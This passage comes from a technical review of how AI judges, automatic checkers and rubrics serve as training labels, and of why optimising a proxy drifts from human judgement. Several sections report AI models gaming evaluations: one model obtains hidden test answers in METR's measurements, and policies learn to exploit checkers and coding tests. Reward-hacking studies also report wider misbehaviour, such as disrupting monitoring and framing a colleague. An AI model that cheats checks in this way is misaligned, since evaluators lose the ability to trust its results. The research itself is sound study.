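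It is also unclear how much written instructions control the verdicts. Lee and colleagues compared a short question with detailed instructions resembling those given to human annotators. The detailed version raised agreement with human labels by 1.3 points on summaries and 0.7 on harmlessness, and lowered it by 0.2 on helpfulness. Most verdicts probably came from the judge's existing tendencies. However, these instructions were not a constitution, and a principle that conflicts with those tendencies might change more labels.

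Written principles still have practical advantages, which *Constitutional AI* lists among its aims. Outsiders can read and dispute a principle much more easily than 100,000 unexplained choices, and a developer can change the objective without collecting new human labels.

### AI and human labels compared

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels on three tasks. For each task, they trained one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels, then trained a policy against each reward model. Three human raters judged each of about 2,000 sets of responses from the policies.

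| Human verdicts on the trained policies | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpful dialogue, neither significantly different from an even split. The policy trained on AI labels did significantly better on harmlessness, but raters judged only whether each reply was harmless, so an evasive, unhelpful reply could also pass.

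The judge's agreement with individual human labels was less impressive, at 78 percent on summaries, 69 percent on helpfulness and 72 percent on harmlessness with the best prompt for each task. Lee and colleagues compared the 78 percent with the 73 to 77 percent agreement that Stiennon and colleagues measured among people. This comparison favours the judge, because the judge was tested only on summary pairs where the original annotator had been highly confident, while the human figures also include pairs that were harder to decide.

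The reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, by about 5 percentage points on summaries and 8 on helpfulness, yet they produced equally good policies. Agreement with human labels is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful a judge's labels will be. Two judge prompts gave summarisation reward models that were 77.9 and 74.2 percent accurate, and the less accurate model produced the better policy.

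These results come from short texts and small policies, and the judge is now several generations old. The researchers also used a language model's verdicts to help choose which saved version of each policy to evaluate, so even the policies trained on human labels involved some AI judging. A summarisation reward model trained on both kinds of label did no better than one trained on human labels alone.

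One experiment offers weak evidence that AI labels work better than human ones. In *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) used DPO to train two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one on human labels and the other on labels from GPT-4 Turbo. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark graded by GPT-4, the model scored 6.99 with GPT-4 Turbo's labels and 6.72 with human ones, compared with 6.75 before this training. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 favoured the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, so they had three annotators compare the two models' answers blind. The annotators preferred the AI-labelled model on 63 of 160 items and the human-labelled one on 46, with 51 ties. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

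The labels also had little effect on the benchmark score. When Devanathan and colleagues reversed half of GPT-4 Turbo's labels, the score rose slightly, to 7.08. Adjusting one training setting raised the score with human labels to 7.18, higher than any score in the comparison, but the researchers did not make the same adjustment for the AI labels.

More recent work supports AI labels under certain conditions. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite Tao and Li's finding that even weak language models, once trained for the task, can give feedback that rivals or exceeds full human annotation. Xia and colleagues (2026) tested methods for statistically correcting an AI judge's bias in sentiment generation, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. These methods came close to training on human labels alone and beat a simple mixture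 of human and AI labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review, concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue, but notes that many systems still use some human supervision to maintain quality.

### Position and length

Lee and colleagues measured position bias by swapping the order of two summaries and counting how often a judge chose the same position both times. The largest PaLM 2 model did so on 18 percent of pairs, the next on 21 percent and the smallest on 56 percent. In these cases the largest model nearly always chose the first summary, while the smaller two nearly always chose the second, so a developer can't correct for position by assuming that every judge favours the first response. These figures are from 2023, and the trend with size suggests that stronger judges have less of this bias.

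Averaging the judge's scores over both orders of a pair cancels a constant preference for one position, but it requires a second query. Showing each pair once in random order requires only one query and turns position bias into random error. Always putting the same model's response first is the worst option, because the bias then helps or hurts that model in every label.

The effect of length is harder to cancel because length is a property of the response itself. In the summarisation experiment, the starting model's summaries averaged 132 characters. Training on AI labels raised this to 164 (24 percent), and training on human labels raised it to 161 (22 percent). Adjusting for length lowered both policies' win rates by 12 points. On this task, AI labels encouraged length about as much as human labels did, although these figures come from the trained policies and don't isolate the judge's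 own preference. For helpful dialogue, the adjustment lowered win rates by only 2 or 3 points.

### Errors that average out and errors that training reinforces

Two judges with the same agreement rate can have very different effects on training. In an invented example, one response in each pair is better, and the better response is the longer one half the time. Judge R picks the better response 80 percent of the time, regardless of length. Judge L picks it 95 percent of the time when it is longer and 65 percent of the time when it is shorter, so Judge L's average is also 80 percent.

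Under the Bradley-Terry model, a choice probability of $p$ corresponds to a score gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Let $q$ be the points that a reward model gives for being better and $\ell$ the points it gives for being longer. Judge R's labels imply $q = 1.39$ and $\ell = 0$. Judge L's imply

$$q + \ell = \log\tfrac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.94, \qquad q - \ell = \log\tfrac{0.65}{0.35} = 0.62,$$

so $q = 1.78$ and $\ell = 1.16$. A reward model trained on judge L's labels would favour the longer of two equally good responses 76 percent of the time. A policy could then raise its score by padding its answers, whereas under judge R it would gain nothing from padding.

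Collecting more labels reduces only the kind of error judge R makes. The estimate of judge R's 80 percent rate has a standard error of 4 points with 100 labels and 0.4 points with 10,000. The extra labels also make the estimate of judge L's preference for length more precise, so the reward model learns that bias more reliably.

Human annotators share biases too, but when a project uses many of them, some of their individual quirks cancel out. When one model labels the whole dataset, its quirks affect every label.

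Xia and colleagues warn that mixing a small number of human comparisons into a large AI-labelled set does not generally correct the bias in the AI labels and may reinforce it. Suppose people prefer response A to response B in 70 percent of comparisons of a certain kind, and the AI judge prefers A in 30 percent. If 1 percent of the labels come from people, A wins 30.4 percent of the time, so the reward model still learns to prefer B.

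### When related models write, label and grade

AI judges can also favour text from particular models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested judges that were related to the model that produced a system's training data. They gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, then trained separate copies of a smaller "student" model to imitate each one's responses. The students had received no earlier instruction training, so that no other model's style would interfere. The same three models then judged the students against each other on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

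Each result compares two judges on the same pair of students. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 55.1 percent against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8 percent. If $d$ is the gap between these two figures and $a$ is their average, Li and colleagues' preference leakage score simplifies to

$$\frac{d}{4a(1-a)} = \frac{0.183}{4 \times 0.4595 \times 0.5405} = 0.184.$$

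For two closely matched students, a score of 18.4 percent means that the judges' win rates differ by about 18 points in favour of their own students. The table averages the scores over both benchmarks.

| Models that wrote the data and judged | Mistral 7B student | Qwen 2.5 14B student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

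Both large effects involve Gemini, so a strong bias in that one judge could explain much of the result. Li and colleagues had three annotators compare the student models' answers to 100 questions. Relative to the annotators' judgments, Gemini favoured its own students the most and Llama favoured its own the least.

The effect weakened as the judge and the model that wrote the data became less closely related. For the Mistral student and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score was 23.6 percent when the same model wrote the data and judged. It was 19 to 22 percent when a model trained on the judge's output wrote the data. It fell to 8.9 percent when the judge was closely related to the writer, as GPT-4 Turbo is to GPT-4o, and to 2.8 percent when the judge came from an older series.

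One variant directly concerns preference labels. Li and colleagues first trained the student on human-written text, then had GPT-4o or Gemini choose one response from each pair and trained the student on those choices with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2 percent. Most of the leakage in the main experiment therefore seems to have come from imitating a model's text, and training on its choices alone seems to cause much less. Even the 5.2 percent may be partly noise, because a third variant with no training scored −2.7 percent.

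Recognition doesn't seem to explain why the judges favour their own students. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did little better than guessing. A small classifier could tell the three students' answers apart 82 percent of the time, so the answers did differ consistently. Rewriting the answers to remove distinctive style lowered one leakage score from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, and removing formatting lowered it to 9.8 percent. Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming.

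Disagreement between two judges doesn't show which one is wrong, so Li and colleagues also used pairs that people had already labelled. They counted how often GPT-4 chose a related student's answer when people had preferred the other one, and how often it made the opposite mistake. The first error rate was 17.8 percentage points higher. Telling the judge to be impartial didn't reduce the gap, which was then 18.3 points.

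Related models can write the responses in a preference dataset, label them, and grade the policy trained on them. GPT-4 was one of the models that wrote responses for UltraFeedback, and it also scored them. AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench have all used GPT-4 as their grader. If GPT-4 gives higher scores to responses in its own style, the labels favour that style, the policy learns it, and the benchmark rewards it again. The benchmark scores then appear to confirm the labels, although both depend on GPT-4's preferences. Li and colleagues used related models for writing and grading in their main experiment, and for labelling and grading in their DPO variant, but they did not measure the full cycle.

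### UltraFeedback and a second opinion

UltraFeedback covers more than 60,000 prompts, with responses from 17 language models. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked its preference labels by scoring the chosen and rejected response in each pair with a separate reward model, FsfairX. For UltraFeedback and three other datasets, the chosen response scored higher in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs.

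Djuhera and colleagues describe the other 20 to 30 percent as misaligned. Some of UltraFeedback's labels are arbitrary, because GPT-4 sometimes gave the chosen and rejected responses the same score. But an agreement rate can't show which source is wrong. If GPT-4's labels were always right, FsfairX would be wrong on 20 to 30 percent of pairs, and vice versa. Two equally accurate judges that were each right on 82 to 89 percent of pairs, with independent errors, would also agree 70 to 80 percent of the time.

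FsfairX is not an independent check on UltraFeedback's labels either, because its training data included UltraFeedback, along with HH-RLHF and SHP. It may agree with a label only because it learned GPT-4's bias. If it disagrees, it may have corrected a GPT-4 mistake or learned a conflicting preference from the Reddit votes in SHP.

The other three datasets in the 70 to 80 percent range included HelpSteer2, which was labelled by humans, so this level of disagreement isn't specific to AI labels. Agreement was higher on a set of code pairs where one version had planted bugs and the difference was easier to see.

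Training results give some support to FsfairX. Djuhera and colleagues trained two models on only the HelpSteer3 pairs where FsfairX agreed with the human label, and average benchmark scores rose by 0.72 and 0.37 points. But these benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following, so the gains don't show that FsfairX was closer to what people would endorse. The experiment also filtered human labels, and GPT-4's mistakes in UltraFeedback may be of a different kind.

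### Where a judge may do better than a hurried annotator

Human labels contain mistakes and arbitrary choices, so an AI judge that disagrees with them isn't always wrong. A judge can apply the same instructions to every pair without getting tired or rushing. If the developer always takes the judge's most probable answer, the judge will normally return the same verdict on the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people don't always do so. But AI judges aren't fully consistent either, since even the largest PaLM 2 judge chose by position on 18 percent of summary pairs.

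The strongest evidence that AI labels can outperform ordinary human labels comes from Lee and colleagues' work on harmlessness in short conversations. Models trained on AI labels gave harmless responses 88 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for models trained on human labels. The human labels came from HH-RLHF, whose harmlessness labels did worse than its helpfulness labels in an audit by Yeh, Tao and colleagues. The AI labels may have done better because the human labels were poor, although nobody has tested this explanation. On summaries and helpful dialogue, AI labels did about as well as human labels.

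Models trained on AI labels also score higher on some benchmarks. A Llama model averaged 51.4 when Djuhera and colleagues trained it on UltraFeedback and 50.4 when they trained it on HelpSteer2. A Qwen model scored 58.4 and 57.0. But UltraFeedback covers about six times as many prompts, so these differences may come from its size or subject matter rather than its labels.

A strong judge may also know facts that a hurried worker doesn't, which should help most on questions with definite answers. Preference leakage was also smallest on those questions. None of these experiments directly tested whether a judge outperforms annotators because of its knowledge. The evidence is weakest for writing, personal advice and questions of value, where people disagree and a judge's stylistic preferences have more influence. Lee and colleagues recommend treating labels from trained human experts as the gold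 standard in medicine, law and employment.

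## Labels from tests and other automatic checkers

When a question has a definite answer, a developer may be able to use a program instead of a person to judge the response. The program can compare the answer with a key, or run submitted code to see whether it works. These checks are fast and cheap, and most of them ignore length and style. But a program checks only what someone has specified, so a response can pass even if an expert would reject it.

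### Training on pass marks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the results of such checks directly as rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of the errors that checkers make in this kind of training. In the usual procedure, the policy makes several attempts at one problem, and the checker gives each attempt a pass mark of 1 or a fail mark of 0. The training program then compares each attempt with its group:

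$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the mark for attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average mark, $s$ is the standard deviation of its marks, and $A_i$ is the attempt's advantage. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, those two each have an advantage of 1.73 and the others each have −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the policy learns nothing from that problem.

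This method needs no reward model, but the pass/fail marks work like preference labels because every passing attempt in a group counts as better than every failing one.

### What wrong marks teach

A false pass marks a wrong attempt as correct, and a false failure marks a correct attempt as wrong. In an invented example, a problem asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list. The tests call a function named `largest`, although the problem doesn't mention that name. The tests use two lists, (1, 4, 9) and (2, 3), which both end with their largest number.

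| Attempt | Correct? | Mark | Advantage | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `largest`, compares all the numbers | Yes | 1 | +1 | More programs like this, as intended |
| `largest`, returns the last number | No | 1 (false pass) | +1 | More programs that return the last number |
| `maximum`, compares all the numbers | Yes | 0 (false failure) | −1 | Fewer correct programs with a different name |
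| `largest`, returns the first number | No | 0 | −1 | Fewer programs like this, as intended |

The false pass trains the policy to use a method that fails on most lists, while the false failure discourages a sound method and trains the policy to guess a name it was not given.

Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong attempts that pass and $\rho^-$ the share of correct attempts that fail. Correct attempts then pass at a rate of $1-\rho^-$ and wrong ones at a rate of $\rho^+$, and the difference between these rates is

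$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

In the table, half the wrong attempts pass and half the correct ones fail, so $J = 0$ and a pass gives no information about correctness. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses random errors of this kind. If $J$ is above zero, errors mainly slow learning, but if it is below zero, training favours wrong attempts and the policy gets worse. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors showed the predicted change at zero.

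Policies can sometimes learn from very unreliable marks. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the marks on 40 percent of questions, which makes $J$ equal to 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent when trained with correct marks. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30 percent of the marks were wrong, so tolerance for wrong marks depends on the model.

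A false pass does the most damage when the policy can learn what triggers it and produce the trigger at will, so an error rate alone doesn't show how much harm a checker will do. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly passed any answer containing a particular word. The policy learned to use the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, against 85.6 percent with a reliable checker. When a different trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it. In a third case, incomplete tests for programming problems raised the training reward by about 8 points while accuracy on other problems hardly changed.

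This evidence comes mostly from Qwen models, which appear in 44 of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy. One of these models gained 21 points on a mathematics test when researchers rewarded it at random, and 29 points when they rewarded correct answers, so a rising score doesn't prove that the checker was sound. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped. One possible reason is that the model had already seen many of the test problems.

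### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

An output can pass a test that works properly and still not satisfy an expert. In open-source software, the relevant experts are the maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into a project. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared automated tests with expert review of the same code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the developers' human-written tests 38 percent of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the patches (proposed code changes) and judged that none could be merged without further work. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them also had poor documentation, and one didn't carry out the task correctly.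 The staff estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes each on average, compared with the average of 1.3 hours people had spent on the original tasks.

That sample was tiny, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used a stronger design. It drew on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, where a patch must pass the tests that accompanied the original human fix. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the problems. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025. Without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it or request changes.

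The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 percent of these, so expert review is inconsistent too. METR adjusted for this by dividing acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34 percent into 50 percent. Maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24 points below the test pass rates after the adjustment, and 35 points below without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

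Maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code, and others for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. Whether the second group counts as false passes depends on what the developer wants. A developer who wants working code can accept an untidy patch, but for one who wants a patch that a project can merge, the tests check only part of the goal.

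METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers also lacked the automated tools they normally use. METR says newer models might do better.

The choice of criterion also changes how long a task a model appears able to handle. METR's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant a maintainer's approval. Both figures are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are similar in length, but METR considers the large gap between them reliable.

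### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified also contains tests that fail correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138.

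In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description didn't mention, so a correct solution that gave the function a different name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered features that the description didn't mention. One original patch had fixed three faults, and its tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one.

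The 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the full benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed. It corresponds to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent, and the remaining problems may contain other flaws.

METR's maintainers found far fewer cases of tests rejecting valid solutions. They reviewed 31 AI patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. The two results are compatible because OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a working solution, while METR asked whether a maintainer would accept patches that models had written. A maintainer might reject a patch for its style even if a test had wrongly failed it. METR's sample was also small and not random.

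A model that has seen the original fix can pass a flawed test that an equally capable model would fail without that knowledge, and this can hide the flaw. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes, which helped it identify a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't.

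OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 as broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

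Some of those tests were too strict, but others covered so little of the task that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers named low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark. The best reported pass rate was 80.3 percent, so if only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, the model passed broken tasks that make up at least 10 percent of the benchmark.

### How the treatment of cheating changed a measurement

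Even with sound tests, someone has to decide how to treat a pass that a model obtained by cheating. METR (2026) faced this decision in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the evaluation, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. On some tasks, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same agent setup.

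| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if METR discards those attempts and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50 percent, so the length of these tasks could be above, at or below the model's horizon, depending on how METR counts cheating.

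None of the three rules for scoring cheating clearly measures what the model can do. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating as failure may underestimate its ability. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success measures the model's ability to get a pass by any means, including cheating.

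METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI provided. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

In RLVR, any cheating that the checker misses receives full reward, as under the third rule. Training then makes the cheating more likely.

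### When exploiting a check affects other behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to exploit their coding tests also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. The researchers first told a model about ways to exploit its checks, either in the prompt or by training it on made-up documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the exploits worked, and measured its behaviour in six evaluations, including tests of whether it would disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague.

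The Anthropic team reported one remedy, inoculation prompting, which involves telling the model during training that it may use the exploits. This permission is meant to keep the model from learning to associate exploiting a check with breaking rules.

Outsiders don't have access to Anthropic's models or training details, so *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. When the prompt described the exploits but told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them in most training setups. When the information came only from documents, only the two Olmo models learned the exploits.

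The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the four Olmo runs that used documents, the average rate of misbehaviour across the six evaluations ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 percent. Most of this came from the evaluation about framing a colleague. In one run, the model misbehaved 65 percent of the time in that evaluation and no more than 5.5 percent in any other.

The documents may also have caused some of the misbehaviour. Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, made two of the four models misbehave more, whereas Anthropic had reported no such effect. They therefore compared each model with a control given the same training with the exploits disabled. The larger Olmo model behaved significantly worse than its control. The result for the smaller model was less clear because its control also became slightly worse.

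It is also uncertain how well inoculation prompting works elsewhere. A commenter on the post by Golechha and colleagues noted that a prompt inviting the model to use the exploits had produced the highest average rate of misbehaviour, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result, but cautioned that the error bars were fairly wide. Both teams gave their models information about the exploits, so neither study shows how often ordinary training leads to wider misbehaviour.

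### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a response. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give five points for advising the user to call an ambulance and two for asking about medication, and deduct three for inventing a dose. Usually a person writes the criteria and a language model decides whether the response meets each one. Rubrics therefore fall between human judgement and automatic checking, and they let developers train models on questions that have no answer key.

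*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares rubric scores with direct preferences from the same pool of practising lawyers. For each of 30 realistic legal tasks, legal experts wrote a rubric and Claude Opus 4.6 produced answers at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons between pairs of answers.

| Agreement with the intended order | Direct comparison | Rubric scores |
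|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation per task (1 = same order) | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgements in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |

Direct comparisons also took less than half the time, and language models that graded the answers showed the same pattern. A lawyer may recognise the better of two memos without being able to list in advance everything that makes it better, so a rubric written by that lawyer may leave some of it out.

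The test depends on whether the answers had the intended levels of quality, which the researchers tried to produce by changing the model's instructions. An experienced lawyer found the differences realistic, but they may not match those between answers that models give in normal use. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, also points out that a preference alone gives no reasons and doesn't establish whether either answer is good enough. A rubric can do both, and a developer can inspect or change its criteria.

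Other evidence is more favourable to rubrics. In *iRULER* (2026), a rubric raised the agreement between a language model's essay scores and those of two writing tutors from 0.76 to 0.88 on weighted kappa. The tutors had used rubrics in their own teaching for years, so the model was applying criteria in much the same way as they did. However, in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without human data increased language-model judges' agreement with one another but not with people.

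A model can also apply a rubric differently than an expert would. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority preference of three experts on 75.3 percent of 100 samples, with a kappa of 0.44. On individual criteria, it and two other models were stricter than the experts, probably because the models treated partly met criteria differently. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that agreement with people was about 20 points higher when graders could only mark a criterion as met or unmet than when they could also give partial credit.

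Training on rubrics can improve a model more than training on a single overall grade. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tested several kinds of reward on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. A model trained on a judge's overall grades scored 23.9 percent, or 31.7 percent if the judge also saw a reference answer. A model trained on human-written rubrics scored 34.8 percent. With model-written rubrics, the score was 35.9 percent if the model writing them had seen a reference answer and 32.0 percent if it hadn't.

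HealthBench uses a language model to apply criteria that doctors wrote, so it may favour models trained on this kind of grading. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges without a rubric preferred the original model to the rubric-trained one on 78.4 percent of prompts, even though a strong model had applied the rubric during training. Applying a rubric more accurately doesn't help if the rubric leaves out what people value.

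### Where automatic checkers are more reliable than people

The case for automatic checkers is strongest for mathematics problems with a single final answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99 percent of the answers that rule-based checkers accept on such problems are correct. People judging difficult answers can do much worse, as time-limited evaluators did in experiments by Wen and colleagues. The tasks differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a persuasive argument doesn't make a correct answer key less reliable.

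The typical mistake of a rule-based checker is to fail a correct answer because of its format. For example, a simple one may accept "1/2" but not "0.5". *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) contrasts these checkers with language-model judges, which often accept wrong answers. On one mathematics test that Gupta and Joshi report, the two made very different errors:

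| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% |

A developer who wants to avoid rewarding wrong answers would choose the rule-based checker here, although the policy would miss some useful training signal. This advantage disappears when correct answers can take many forms. On general science questions, rule-based checkers recognised only 35 to 58 percent of correct answers.

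Formal proofs allow an even stricter check. Lean, a system for writing proofs that a computer can verify, confirms that a proof establishes a stated theorem. It can't confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, so a person still has to check that. In programming, tests match the intended task when they cover all the required behaviour and nothing beyond it. This is easier to achieve for a short, well-defined function than for a change to a large project.

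A correct final answer also doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was valid, so an answer key checks only part of the goal if the developer wants sound reasoning. The same problem arises outside mathematics and code. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training an image generator on a text-recognition score, which measures whether the words in a picture are correct but ignores the rest of the image.

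## Why optimising a proxy widens its gap from human judgement

A proxy can agree with people about almost every ordinary response and still be a bad training target. Suppose a reward model ranks responses as people would, except that it scores one kind of faulty response above everything else. The starting model writes this kind of response once in 1,000 attempts. Only about 0.2 percent of random pairs contain one, so the reward model agrees with people on at least 99.8 percent of pairs. But best-of-$n$ sampling picks a faulty response whenever the $n$ responses include one, which happens 1.6 percent of the time with 16 responses and 63 percent of the time with 1,000.

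*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines the proxy gap as the difference between the true value of a response and its proxy score:

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

Here $r^*$ is what developers want, and $\tilde r$ is the proxy reward, which may come from human annotations, AI labels or programs. A large gap between the two on rare responses hardly affects their average agreement. But optimisation makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that score well only because the proxy overrates them.

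Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways optimising a proxy widens its gap from human judgement: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The four often occur together, but they differ in how much damage they do and whether more labels would help.

### Regressional failure: selecting lucky scores

Regressional failure comes from random error. Suppose a hurried annotator grades responses, and each grade $S$ is the response's true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$. A response with a very high grade is probably good, but the error probably also raised its grade.

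If $X$ and $Z$ are normally distributed, the best prediction of $X$ from $S$ is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of $X$ and $S$ divided by the variance of $S$. Because the error is independent of quality, that covariance is just $\mathrm{Var}(X)$, and the variance of $S$ is $\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)$. The expected quality of a response with grade $s$ is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S=s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\big(s-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big).$$

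When quality and error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so half of the apparent gain is real. For example, if each has a standard deviation of 1, the best-graded of 100 responses will have a grade about 3.5 points above average but quality only about 1.8 points above average. Selecting by error-free grades would have yielded a response 2.5 points above average.

With noise of this kind, the slope is always positive, so a higher grade always means higher expected quality. Even if the error had nine times the variance of quality, a tenth of the apparent gain would still be real.

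*Embedded Agency* (2019) says regressional failure seems the easiest kind to beat, because a developer can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores. When all grades are equally noisy, discounting corrects the expected gain but leaves the ranking unchanged. It improves selection when some grades are more reliable than others. With the standard deviations above, a response graded 3 by one annotator has an expected quality of 1.5, while a response with an average grade of 2.4 from three annotators has an expected quality of 1.8, so the second is the better choice.

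Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the formula above in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, but point out that it can't explain their own experiments, in which true reward eventually fell. Stiennon and colleagues' annotators had also come to dislike heavily optimised summaries. Something other than independent normal noise must have caused those declines.

### Extremal failure: leaving the range of the labels

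Extremal failure occurs when optimisation reaches responses unlike those people labelled. Suppose people value a response at $q + L - L^2/4$, where $q$ is its quality apart from length and $L$ is its extra length in suitable units. A little extra length adds useful detail, but too much makes the response tedious.

The labelled responses all have $L$ close to 0, where the squared term is tiny (0.01 at $L = 0.2$, for example). A reward model fitted to these labels would learn $q + L$.

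| Extra length $L$ | True contribution, $L - L^2/4$ | Proxy's contribution, $L$ | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
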